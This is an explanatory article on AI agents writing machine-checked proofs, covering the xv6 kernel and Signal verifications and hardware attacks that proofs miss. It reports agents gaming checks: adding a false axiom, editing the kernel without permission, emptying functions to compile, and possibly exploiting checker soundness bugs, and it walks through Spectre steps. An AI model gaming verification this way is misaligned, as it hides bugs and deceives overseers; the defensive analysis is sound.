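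Anthropic sells the model, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, this is the strongest evidence so far that AI can prove a modest property of ordinary software that nobody designed for proof.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, more than three times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody is going to read them, so people have to rely on the theorem statements, the axioms and the checker.

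### How a checker can accept a worthless result

An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An agent that couldn't show that j stays below 100 might add an axiom that every number is below 100. That contradicts arithmetic, and since everything follows from a contradiction, the agent could then prove any theorem. In Rocq, the command `Admitted` has a similar effect, because it lets later proofs use an unproved lemma.

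Aria blocks any edit that introduces `Admitted`, assumes the goal as an axiom, or imports further modules. But searching the text of one file can miss an axiom in another. A better defence is an axiom report, in which Rocq or Lean lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas. A reviewer can compare this list with the few axioms that ordinary mathematics needs. The report doesn't list conditions written into the theorem itself, such as SafeJIT's assumption that Linux satisfies its contract, so someone still has to read the theorem.

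An agent can also weaken the theorem, as in the example where it added the condition that `len` is 0. Or it could change a definition and leave the theorem's wording alone. If "inside the buffer" were redefined to include every address, the theorem that all reads are inside the buffer would look the same but no longer rule out any read. Kan and colleagues check that the agent hasn't dropped or altered any lemma it was supposed to prove. For Lean, a tool called a comparator checks a proved theorem against a trusted statement of it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Anthropic used one for Claude's formal proof of that theorem.

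A comparator doesn't help if the trusted statement is wrong. For instance, a specification might contain conditions that no input can satisfy, such as requiring `start` to be above 100 and `start + len` to be at most 100. Every program meets such a specification. One defence is to require an example input that satisfies all the conditions. Sun and colleagues' model checker uses a related test, treating a success as inconclusive if the solver had no conditions to check.

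Changing the program is another way to make the proof easier. This is especially dangerous for theorems about crashes, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The risk is realistic, since Claude emptied functions during the Bun port to get the code to compile. Yang and colleagues ran a "cheat checker" to make sure that agents hadn't modified the task they were given. That works when the code is already correct, but an agent repairing a bug has to change the program, so someone should review the changes and rerun the old tests.

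### Bugs in the proof tools

All these precautions assume that the checker works. A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof tool accept a false statement. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports using an AI model built for cybersecurity to look for soundness bugs in five popular tools, and finding confirmed ones in four: Z3 (a widely used SMT solver), Rocq, Kani (a bounded model checker for Rust) and Verus. It found none in ACL2, an older prover. The post gives this result in a footnote without details, so it is hard to know whether an agent doing ordinary proofs would ever run into these bugs.

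Mereja mentions that Lean's proof checker also had a bug in the summer of 2026, which briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

Soundness bugs in proof checkers matter more when AI writes the proofs. A human expert who found a way to prove that 0 equals 1 would report it. An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might use the bug without anyone noticing, and a malicious agent could look for one. The post proposes paying rewards for soundness bugs and giving them public identifiers, as the security industry does for other vulnerabilities. It also recommends tools that check the checkers, and mentions Candle, a verified proof assistant.

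The most thorough check of an AI-written proof so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had written it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities examined it using several checkers, including Lean's own and others written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This gives more assurance than having several checkers alone, because independent programmers can make the same mistake.

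The communities ran these checks on an inert export, which contains the proof but none of the source files. Lean source files can run code while Lean processes them, so a malicious file might interfere with the check. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, someone also rebuilt the project on an isolated, offline machine and got an identical export of more than 61 billion bytes. The axiom report showed that the five central theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

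Verification teams could use the same procedure for software proofs in Lean. Using it with Verus is harder because Verus doesn't normally produce a complete proof for another program to check, so its users have to trust both Verus and its solver. Reviewing the theorem is also harder for software. The communities certified that Alpöge's proof states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, and mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis is for more than a century. A reviewer of the xv6 theorem would have to judge 21,000 lines describing a processor.

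## Two large proofs written with AI: the xv6 kernel and the Signal protocol

The xv6 kernel is used at MIT to teach students how operating systems work by having them read and extend it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to prove a theorem about it from scratch in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is roughly 240 lines of proof per line of source code, compared with 23 for seL4. Working with compiled instructions probably explains much of the difference.

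xv6 is harder to verify than its size suggests. Unlike the verified version of seL4, it contains a file system and a disk driver, runs on up to eight cores, and takes interrupts while kernel code is running. Nobody designed it for proof, either. Apart from fixing bugs, the researchers changed very little, for example switching off some unsafe code that students use for debugging.

### A theorem about the console

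The main theorem is about the bytes that enter and leave the computer through its serial console, and about the power going on and off. In outline:

for every run r of the modelled machine: console(r) ∈ Allowed

Here each boot starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, and the first boot starts with a particular disk image. "Allowed" is the set of permitted histories of typing, printing and power events. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only permitted response is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as the shell failing to start `echo` because memory has run out. The guarantee differs for other commands:

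- After `echo again > f` and a reboot, `cat f | grep a` has to print `again`, so the file must survive the reboot.
- `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program in a sandbox. The program may print anything until the power goes off, but it can't damage the kernel, and the theorem fully specifies the next boot.
- `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell. The theorem doesn't restrict what the console shows after that, although the kernel's own data stay consistent.

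A short statement about two words appearing on a screen can cover a lot of code. For the words to appear, the kernel must set up its page tables, find `echo` on the disk, load it, switch between it and the shell, and drive the serial port. The programs `init`, `sh` and `echo` must also be correct.

The theorem only restricts what the machine prints, so a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can start xv6 in an emulator and watch `hello world` appear, which shows that the kernel doesn't satisfy the theorem by printing nothing.

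### Reasoning about one core at a time

In the xv6 model, eight cores, a disk controller and two serial ports can each act between any two steps of a single instruction, which creates too many possible orders for any proof to cover one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, which tracks the ownership of each piece of memory and so lets them reason about one core at a time.

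Suppose two cores each add 1 to a shared counter, `count`. Each core loads the value, adds 1 and then stores the result. If `count` is 5 and both cores load it before either stores, both store 6, and one addition is lost. The kernel prevents this with a lock, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it.

In separation logic, the statement

count ↦ 5

means that `count` contains 5 and also that whoever holds this statement is the only one entitled to read or write `count`. The statement works like a token that nobody can copy. The lock comes with an invariant that is true at every moment:

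(lock ↦ 0 and count ↦ n for some n) or lock ↦ 1

Either the lock is free and the token for `count` is stored with it, or some core has taken the lock and has the token. The proof for a core that adds 1 then goes as follows:

1. The core executes an instruction that writes 1 to the lock and returns the old value, without letting anything happen in between. If the old value was 1, another core has the token, and this core tries again.
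2. If the old value was 0, the token was stored with the lock. The lock now contains 1, so the invariant no longer requires the token to be there, and this core may take it.
3. The core loads, adds and stores. No other core can have the token, so the three steps need no more care than they would on a machine with one core.
4. The core writes 0 to the lock. The invariant now requires the token to be back with the lock, so the core has to return it.

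A function that changed `count` without taking the lock wouldn't have the token, so its proof would fail. Devices follow the same rules. When the kernel sends the disk a request to fill a buffer, it hands over the token for that buffer and gets it back when the request completes.

A further theorem, called adequacy, connects these separate proofs to the machine. If the code on every core and every device obeys the rules, the invariants hold in every execution of the underlying model, whatever the order of events. The theorem also requires a proof that each invariant is true at the start. Otherwise, someone could assume an invariant that can never be true and prove anything from it.

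Before xv6 takes a lock, it reads a field that names the lock's current holder, and it halts the system if the field names the current core. Because writes can be delayed, a core may read an old value. If that value were the core's own name, left from an earlier time when it held the lock, a healthy kernel would halt. This can't happen, because a core always sees its own writes, including the one that removed its name when it last released the lock, and no other core writes that name. The proof therefore tracks the set of values that a core might still see in the field and shows that the core's own name is not among them.

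Tokens can also limit a count. xv6 counts the references to each open file but never checks whether the count overflows. The proof creates a fixed supply of tokens when the machine boots and requires one for each increase, so the count can't exceed the supply.

Interrupts rule out the usual way of specifying a function, {P} C {Q}, which assumes C runs and then finishes. An interrupt can send the core to other code after any instruction, and the interrupted thread may later continue on a different core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead prove statements of the form "from this state, the core can safely keep running forever". Under the specification for taking a lock, the call is safe to start if the caller can show that continuing from the return point with the token will be safe. They then treat the whole kernel, including the programs it runs, as one infinite loop.

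This also works for programs that nobody has verified. The proof covers every instruction the processor could decode and shows that an arbitrary program either stays within its own memory or enters the kernel at the expected address. RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but the researchers had to extend their invariant to allow it.

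An attacker might also try to crash the kernel with a malicious program file. The file can specify a memory range that reaches an address where the kernel keeps a page of its own, and assigning that address twice would halt the system. The code doesn't check for this. It is safe only because the kernel allocates the memory page by page from the bottom up, and the machine runs out long before the kernel reaches that address. In the proof, reaching the line that halts the system would require tokens for more memory than the machine has. The same code could fail on a machine with enough memory.

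### What the researchers had to supply

The agents wrote the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the abstractions. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

The file system shows what kind of help the agents needed. xv6 writes each system call's changes to a log before copying them to their final places, so a power cut leaves either all of the changes or none. Each call may log only a limited number of disk blocks. Looking up a path such as `/a/../b/../c/..` could apparently exceed this limit. If other processes delete `a`, `b` and `c` at the same time, the lookup may have to finish each deletion itself, and a path can contain many more than three directories.

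At first the proof counted every write to the log. This total was too high, because the log stores a block only once even if a call changes it several times. The researchers then had the proof count each block once per call, but that was still not enough for the lookup. The limit does hold, because each process that deletes a directory has already logged the block that the lookup needs to change. Once the researchers asked the agent to count blocks across calls, it could complete the proof.

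That request fits in one sentence, but making it required understanding why the kernel works. Kaashoek is one of xv6's original authors, so the agents got unusually good advice.

If both researchers worked on the project every day, 102 days comes to a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for the original seL4 proof. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the seL4 team had to develop much of its own machinery, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from Iris and the official RISC-V model. The theorems also differ, since seL4's proof relates the kernel to a complete abstract specification, and xv6's covers several cores and the compiled code. Even so, the agents probably account for much of the gap.

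### When the proof was stuck because the kernel was wrong

Every file in xv6 has an inode, a numbered record on disk that describes it. To create a file, the kernel finds an unused inode, marks it as taken, releases the disk block that contains it and then looks the inode up again by its number. The kernel holds no lock between the last two steps, so the proof has to show that no other process can free or change the inode in the meantime.

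The agent could not prove this. In one attempt, it edited the kernel so that the block was never released at that point. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official xv6 repository. In another attempt, the agent added an axiom named `create_fresh_ty`, which showed up in the project's automatic axiom report.

The claim was unprovable because another function, which the kernel calls when it stops using an inode, had a bug. The proof was still difficult after the repair, because a deleted file stays in use as long as some process has it open. The agent also had to show that the kernel could not yet have freed the file's inode for reuse.

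Deleted directories caused similar trouble. In xv6, a process could create a file inside a directory that another process had just deleted, or follow the directory's `..` entry to its parent. By then, the parent's inode number might have been reassigned to a different file. The proof stalled at the lookup function because it had to show that an inode number still referred to the intended inode. The kernel lacked several checks needed to ensure this, and could halt as a result.

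The project found 11 bugs in total, about one for every 600 lines, in a kernel that students had been reading for years. A stuck proof therefore provides useful information about the program. An agent that gets past the obstacle by editing the program or adding an axiom loses that information and may hide a bug.

Limited permissions and the axiom report were enough to catch both shortcuts without anyone reading 1.6 million lines. They would not have caught a mistake in the machine model, such as the fresh disk image at every reboot.

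### What the xv6 theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't guarantee progress. A silent machine satisfies it, so it would still hold if one core held lock A and waited forever for lock B while another held B and waited for A. The proof does exclude this deadlock, because it gives every lock a rank and lets a core take only a lock that ranks above all those it already holds. But this rule is part of the specifications inside the proof, and the main theorem doesn't mention it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every process eventually gets a turn.

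The proof also doesn't cover secrecy between processes. The result about arbitrary programs allows their memory to contain anything, so a kernel that gave Mallory's program a page still full of Alice's data could satisfy it, much like the message server that reused its buffer. This is a serious omission for anyone who rents out space on a shared server.

A RISC-V chip that reorders memory accesses more freely than the model allows would need a new proof, and possibly changes to xv6.

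### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages, and its reference implementation is a library called libsignal. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented a verification of libsignal's main cryptographic guarantees, produced with AlphaProof Code, a system that combines several AI models with human experts. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

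The protocol changes its keys constantly. In simplified form, Alice and Bob begin with a shared secret k₁, and for message number i they compute

mᵢ = G(kᵢ) and kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

They encrypt the message with mᵢ and then delete both mᵢ and kᵢ. G and H are easy to compute, but nobody knows how to reverse them. A thief who copies k₅ from Alice's phone can't compute k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute k₆ and every later key. Alice and Bob therefore regularly exchange fresh random material and mix it into the next key. A thief who no longer has access to the phone can't compute that key or the ones after it.

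According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH sets up the first shared secret, even if the recipient is offline. The Triple Ratchet changes the keys afterwards and includes material meant to withstand quantum computers. The proofs cover confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after a temporary theft of keys.

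Most proofs about cryptographic protocols stop at the design. If a program used k₄ for two messages or mixed in the new material incorrectly, the design would still be sound, but the messages might not be safe. DeepMind therefore worked on the compiled library for 64-bit Arm processors under Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and Linux processes and system calls. The proof then has two parts:

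- The specification of libsignal's cryptographic code has the desired security properties. This part takes about 1.2 million lines of Lean.
- The compiled library behaves as the specification requires. This part takes 5.3 million lines.

Together, the two parts imply that the compiled library has the security properties. The proofs still rely on low-level cryptographic operations, which the specification describes only by contracts and assumptions. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since nobody has proved that functions like G and H are hard to reverse. Others concern code that someone could verify separately.

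People and models wrote the security goals together, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. Agents then audited the result and marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine. If the codebase means the Lean files, that 1 per cent is about 65,000 lines, nearly ten times the length of xv6's source code. According to Libnanews, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions.

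DeepMind's researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They report that most of their effort went into specifications, and that writing these for real code also tested the published literature on the protocol. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would be taking an exam it had written itself.

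### How much the Signal result establishes

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that it covered. This could mean that the code is good, or that the specifications were too weak to expose its faults. To test the second possibility, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

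A proof of insecurity is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, since an agent can also fail because it isn't good enough. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports the weaker result that nobody could verify the protocol while the bugs were present. Either way, the specifications are strong enough to exclude two real mistakes. That is only modest evidence that they would exclude unknown ones, because the team knew which bugs it was looking for.

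DeepMind also had a head start, because experts had already stated many of the security goals formally and removed some of the problems. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, explains that his company, Cryspen, helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH after its publication in 2023. Cryspen then worked on the ratchet's quantum-resistant part from the start of its design through its implementation.

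DeepMind claims to be the first to verify the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. Cryspen had already contributed to the formal analysis of an implementation, although Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, says the earlier work covered smaller portions of the code. DeepMind's claim is reasonable if it refers to how much of the library one proof covers.

DeepMind says its project took four weeks, while such work usually takes teams of experts years. A more cautious estimate comes from a smaller project, an AI-assisted proof about a memory-safety checker for the programming language Move. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That would be about four or five times faster, though the time without AI is necessarily a guess.

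The guarantee doesn't cover the Signal app. Tom's Hardware notes that someone could add code to the app that copies messages before encryption, and the proof would probably not reveal it. An attacker with continuing access to the phone can also read messages there. The article still concludes that the result means Signal is safe, but a proof about its cryptographic code can't establish that.

### Other proofs about Signal's code

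Signal Shot, a public project by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, has a similar goal but works on the source code. The three groups want to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code. Anyone who relies on the result will have to trust the compiler and the translation.

The Foundation has already worked on several of the pieces. Slides by Tegmark show specifications and proofs for the quantum-resistant ratchet, including those for routines that multiply polynomials and convert them to bytes. They also show a plan that divides the PQXDH proof into smaller tasks. *PQXDH in Lean*, by Braga, formalises PQXDH and X3DH, the older protocol it replaced, and defines what it means for an attacker to break them. Braga's formalisation concerns the protocols' design, so it would not reveal a programming error in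 libsignal.

Beneath the protocol is the arithmetic. Signal's key exchange uses curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that calculates with whole numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such numbers are too long for a processor's registers, so on 64-bit machines the library can store each one in five pieces:

a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

Multiplying two of these numbers produces parts that are multiples of 2²⁵⁵. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves remainder 19 on division by p, the code replaces 2²⁵⁵ with 19 in those parts and adds them to the low-order pieces. A contract for the multiplication function need only require that the result equal a × b modulo p. The proof has to show that the pieces, carries and multiplications by 19 always produce that result without overflowing a register.

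*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that produced a new proof of curve25519-dalek in hours. It also verified a previously unverified Rust implementation of ChaCha20, an encryption method. It didn't change the executable code in either case. The hours don't include the time spent writing the contracts and the library of trusted mathematical facts, which CryptoProver receives as input. The ChaCha20 proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

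| Work | What it covers | Level | What it leaves out or trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braga | X3DH and PQXDH | protocol design | the code |
| Signal Shot (planned) | the protocol and its Rust implementation | source code | the compiler and the translation to Lean |
| CryptoProver | curve25519-dalek | source code | the contracts, a library of facts, the compiler |
| AlphaProof Code | PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet | compiled code | low-level cryptography, the machine model, the app |

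CryptoProver verifies the kind of low-level code that DeepMind assumed to be correct, so the two results seem complementary. But CryptoProver works in Verus on Rust source code, while DeepMind's theorem is in Lean and is about Arm instructions. Joining them would require proving that the compiled arithmetic does what the source code does, and that both teams' contracts mean the same thing.

### From thousands of lines to larger systems

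At xv6's ratio of proof to code, a proof of all 87,000 lines of the HACMS helicopter's mission software would take about 21 million lines. Anthropic and Theorem's 180 million lines about open-source libraries show that agents can write that much, so the proof's length is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The human contribution may be harder to scale up. The helicopter's software is about 13 times as long as xv6. If the work grew in proportion, the researchers would have to write prompts as long as 39 research papers, and the project would take more than three and a half years. The work might grow more slowly, because later projects can reuse earlier ones. For example, Ebner built SafeJIT partly on the xv6 team's logic and processor model. But it might grow faster, because the hardest parts of the xv6 proof depended on how several functions interact, and larger programs have many more such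 interactions.

Both teams also chose software that experts understood well. One of xv6's authors worked on its proof, and Signal had published specifications and years of earlier analysis. Neither project shows how agents would handle a program whose authors have left and whose internal rules nobody wrote down. An agent stuck on a proof about such a program would have nobody to ask why the code works or whether it is correct. UA.News reports that DeepMind regards extending this work to large amounts of code as a task still to be done.

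## Attacks through the chip that a software proof does not cover

The theorems about xv6 and Signal describe what software does on a modelled processor. Real processors also guess which instructions come next and run them early, memory cells lose electric charge, and some chips contain design mistakes. Attackers can exploit all three even when the software has no bugs. Such an attack makes the machine do something that the model rules out or ignores, so the theorem still holds for the model but no longer describes that machine.

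### Leaks from instructions that should never have run

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. Meanwhile, it guesses how the next check will turn out and carries on, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results and restores its registers. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded instructions still leave traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Designers had assumed that discarding the results and restoring the registers made wrong guesses harmless.

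Suppose the message server contains these lines, adapted from their example:

```c
if (i < size)
    y = table[msg[i] * 256];
```

Mallory controls `i`. She also runs a program on the same computer, and that program can read `table`, perhaps because both programs use the same library. A byte of Alice's password, the letter K (numerical code 75), lies 5,000 bytes after the start of `msg`.

1. Mallory sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
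2. She pushes `size` and `table` out of the cache and asks for i = 5,000.
3. While `size` is on its way from memory, the processor guesses that the check succeeds. It reads 75 from `msg[5000]` and loads `table[19200]` into the cache, because 75 × 256 = 19,200.
4. `size` arrives and the check fails. The processor undoes everything except the change to the cache.
5. Mallory times a read of every 256th entry in `table`. Only entry 19,200 is fast, so the secret byte is 75.

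A proof that the server never reads outside `msg` assumes that code behind a failed check does not run. This is true in the instruction set, which defines only the final contents of registers and memory. A secrecy proof based on the same definition also misses leaks through the cache, whose contents depend on the password even though the server's reply does not. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes the general effect, in which an attacker can get around a program's invariants and run code that should be unreachable.

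In a second variant, Mallory trains the processor to mispredict a jump whose destination the server computes at run time. She picks a destination in the server's own code where a few instructions happen to leak data. The attack doesn't require a vulnerability in the server. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and from JavaScript inside a browser.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the same time, describes an attack that defeats a different assumption, that page tables stop a program from using the kernel's data. When an ordinary program tries to read a kernel address, the processor raises an error. But the affected Intel chips let the next few instructions use the forbidden value before the error took effect, and those instructions could record it in the cache. The researchers read kernel memory at up to 503 KB per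 second. At that speed, copying 16 GB would take about nine hours.

It is hard to tell whether such leaks are becoming rarer. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), about testing isolation boundaries for them, cites new work on speculative attacks from 2022, 2023 and 2024, so researchers were still studying these attacks six years after Spectre. *Janus* (2026) proposes a compiler-based defence for ARM processors, which suggests that hardware hasn't solved the problem, although older chips would need protection even if newer ones were fixed.

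### Memory that changes without a write

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any bit in it. The charge leaks away, so the memory rewrites every row about every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row also slightly disturbs the rows next to it. A program that opens the same row tens of thousands of times before the next rewrite can flip bits in those neighbouring rows. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the 2014 study that introduced Rowhammer, reports that the study found such flips in 110 of 129 memory modules.

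Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. In the xv6 model, every read returns a value from the log of writes, but a flipped bit produces a value that was never written. In the proof about the shared counter, the core that holds the token can rely on `count` staying at 5, but a single flip can turn 5 into 4 or 7.

Attackers often target page tables. If a bit flip makes one of an attacker's page-table entries point to a page table, the attacker can edit that table and reach the rest of memory. *ρHammer* (2025) describes attacks of this kind on two recent generations of Intel processors. In its tests, the older methods used for comparison produced no flips on either generation, although earlier work had reported about 133 a minute on one generation. The new method averaged 995 and 2,291 flips a minute on the two generations. Searches of 38 and 35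 seconds found 61 and 43 exploitable flips, respectively.

Industry has responded by changing both memory controllers and memory chips, as *Retrospective* (2023) recounts. DDR4 memory watches for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but *Thunderhammer* (2025) cites attacks that use irregular access patterns to evade this defence. DDR5, the next generation, looked safer at first, when the first successful attack on it worked on only one module in ten. *TFL* (2026) explains that the cells were no sturdier, and that other measures, some of them undocumented, made it harder to open a row often enough for an attack. A later attack called Phoenix overcame those measures.

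Newer DRAM seems to be more vulnerable to Rowhammer. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) tested three modules from one manufacturer with chips of the same capacity. The first bit flip in a row took an average of 43,840 openings of each neighbouring row in the module from 2016, 15,398 in the one from 2021 and 9,684 in the one from 2023. At about 49 nanoseconds per opening, the value that *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) uses in its simulations, an attacker could flip a bit in the 2023 module in less than a millisecond. Three modules are a tiny sample, but *RowPress* (2023) also reports that Rowhammer gets worse as cells shrink.

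Researchers have also found new forms of disturbance. RowPress flips bits by holding a row open for a long time, so it needs far fewer openings. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes an effect that travels along the chip's columns, so opening one row can disturb up to 3,072 others. The researchers demonstrated it on 216 DDR4 chips and 4 of a faster type, and they expect it to worsen in future chips.

### An instruction that ignores the page tables

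GhostWrite is a flaw that makes T-Head's C910 and C920 processors depart from their instruction set, whereas Spectre can affect a processor that follows its instruction set exactly. A faulty vector instruction, one of a group meant to process many values at once, lets an ordinary program write any byte to any physical address, bypassing the page tables that should confine the program to its own memory. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) ran short random instruction sequences on eight RISC-V processors from three manufacturers, looked for results that differed from the majority, and found GhostWrite within the first second of testing.

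The researchers' attack changed the kernel routine that identifies the user running a program so that it always returned 0, the administrator's ID. It then ran `su`, a standard tool for switching users, which treated the attacker as the administrator and required no password. The attack took less than a second and succeeded every time on three boards. The researchers also demonstrated the flaw on rented cloud servers.

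The xv6 theorem assumes that the chip correctly implements its instruction set, and the C910 does not. Under the theorem, an unverified program in the sandbox can't damage the kernel, because in the Sail model every memory access by a program goes through the page tables. If xv6 ran on a C910, such a program could overwrite the kernel one byte at a time. T-Head has published source code for the C910, but that code leaves out the vector extension, so even a proof about the published design would not have revealed the bug.

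Thomas and colleagues also found instruction sequences that let any program halt the C906, the C908 and SpacemiT's X60. Altogether, five of the eight processors had at least one new vulnerability. The paper also lists several recent design errors in more mature processors from Intel and AMD. Those companies can often repair such errors by updating the processor's internal code, but the RISC-V chips lack that option.

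### How much software can repair

Programmers can remove some timing leaks from their own code. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes longer the more characters are right, so an attacker can work out the password one character at a time. Constant-time code always compares every character. More generally, for all secrets a and a′ and every public input m,

trace(a, m) = trace(a′, m)

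where "trace" is the list of branches the program takes and addresses it accesses. This is provable in the same way as the secrecy property for Alice and Mallory. Comparing a few extra characters costs almost nothing, but a database can't easily hide which records it looks up. The usual proof also considers only the path the program really takes, so Spectre may still break the guarantee. *SoK* (2021) surveys formal semantics that include wrong guesses, which could close this gap if the model allowed every guess that the chip can make. Kocher and colleagues wanted instruction sets to state what processors may leak, because software developers otherwise have nothing definite to rely on.

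A barrier instruction makes the processor wait until earlier checks have finished. Putting one after `if (i < size)` stops the leak in the example but brings back the delay that speculation was meant to avoid. If each wait took 300 cycles on a 3 GHz processor, a million waits a second would take a tenth of a core's time. The waits would usually be shorter, since `size` is often in the cache already. Someone also has to find every place that needs a barrier. Kocher and colleagues regarded such countermeasures as makeshift and specific to particular processors.

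When the kernel switches between users, it can clear the cache and the stored branch predictions. The next program then starts slowly, because refilling a typical 32 KB cache takes 512 reads of 64 bytes. Clearing doesn't separate programs running at the same time on different cores, since the cores usually share the largest cache. Giving each user a separate computer does separate them, but it leaves more hardware idle. Separate computers don't help inside a browser, which runs strangers' code on the user's own machine.

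Meltdown has a much better remedy. Operating systems used to keep the kernel in every program's address space to save time. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains how kernel page-table isolation removes it, which leaves a Meltdown program almost nothing to read. This isolation does not prevent Spectre, but Lipp and colleagues found that it largely prevented Meltdown, and Windows, Linux and Apple's OS X all adopted versions of it.

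An operating system can defend against Rowhammer by leaving unused guard rows between different programs' data. Using every second row as a guard takes up half the memory, and an effect that reaches thousands of rows could still get past the guards. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites four software-only defences published from 2017 to 2022 and a 2018 paper on defeating Rowhammer defences.

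Owners of some computers can install error-correcting memory without replacing the processor. It typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which let it repair one flipped bit in the group or detect two. Three or more may go unnoticed. When Luo and colleagues opened both neighbours of a row 500,000 times, one module averaged about 25,700 flips from 1 to 0 per row. If a row holds 8 KB, that is about 25 flips in every group of 64 bits. The researchers controlled the memory directly, so an attacker on an ordinary computer gets far fewer flips. Error correction should therefore stop many attacks and turn others into crashes, but some could still succeed.

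GhostWrite has a complete software remedy, which is to disable the vector extension, as Linux does from version 6.14. When CISPA, the institute behind the discovery, announced it, Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, warned that this also makes core functions of the processor unusable. Thomas and colleagues later measured the slowdown for two basic operations:

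| Processor | Copying memory | Filling memory |
|---|---|---|
| C910 | up to 33% slower | up to 8% slower |
| C908 | up to 77% slower | up to 2% slower |
| X60 | up to 65% slower | up to 11% slower |

Whole programs may slow down much less, but the researchers couldn't measure this on a complete system because no Linux distribution yet used vector instructions in its kernel and standard libraries. Disabling the vector extension also prevents the halts on the C908 and X60. The C906 has no remedy because the chip cannot turn off the faulty instructions.

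Nearly all these attacks require the attacker to run code on the machine. One advantage of verifying everything is that a computer that accepts only programs with proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would keep out a program that uses GhostWrite or halts the C906. But outsiders can sometimes disturb memory without running a program on the processor. *Thunderhammer* describes bit flips caused by devices on PCIe and Thunderbolt connections. It also mentions an earlier attack through a network card. That attack depends on how the network software uses the cache.

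### Omohundro's proposal for Rowhammer

Steve Omohundro considers existing Rowhammer defences "fairly hacky" because attackers keep finding ways around them. He thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model that includes the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. Engineers might use the model to identify every dangerous access pattern, then translate programs into equivalent versions that provably never produce one. If this worked, it would protect chips already in use.

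A simple version of the rule for translated programs would be

for every row r and every 64 ms: openings(r − 1) + openings(r + 1) < T

where T is the lowest total that can flip a bit. The translator could add code that counts accesses and pauses before they reach the limit. To open any row at most 4,000 times in 64 milliseconds, a program would have to space those openings 16 microseconds apart on average, instead of 49 nanoseconds. Few honest programs would suffer, because the cache normally handles repeated reads.

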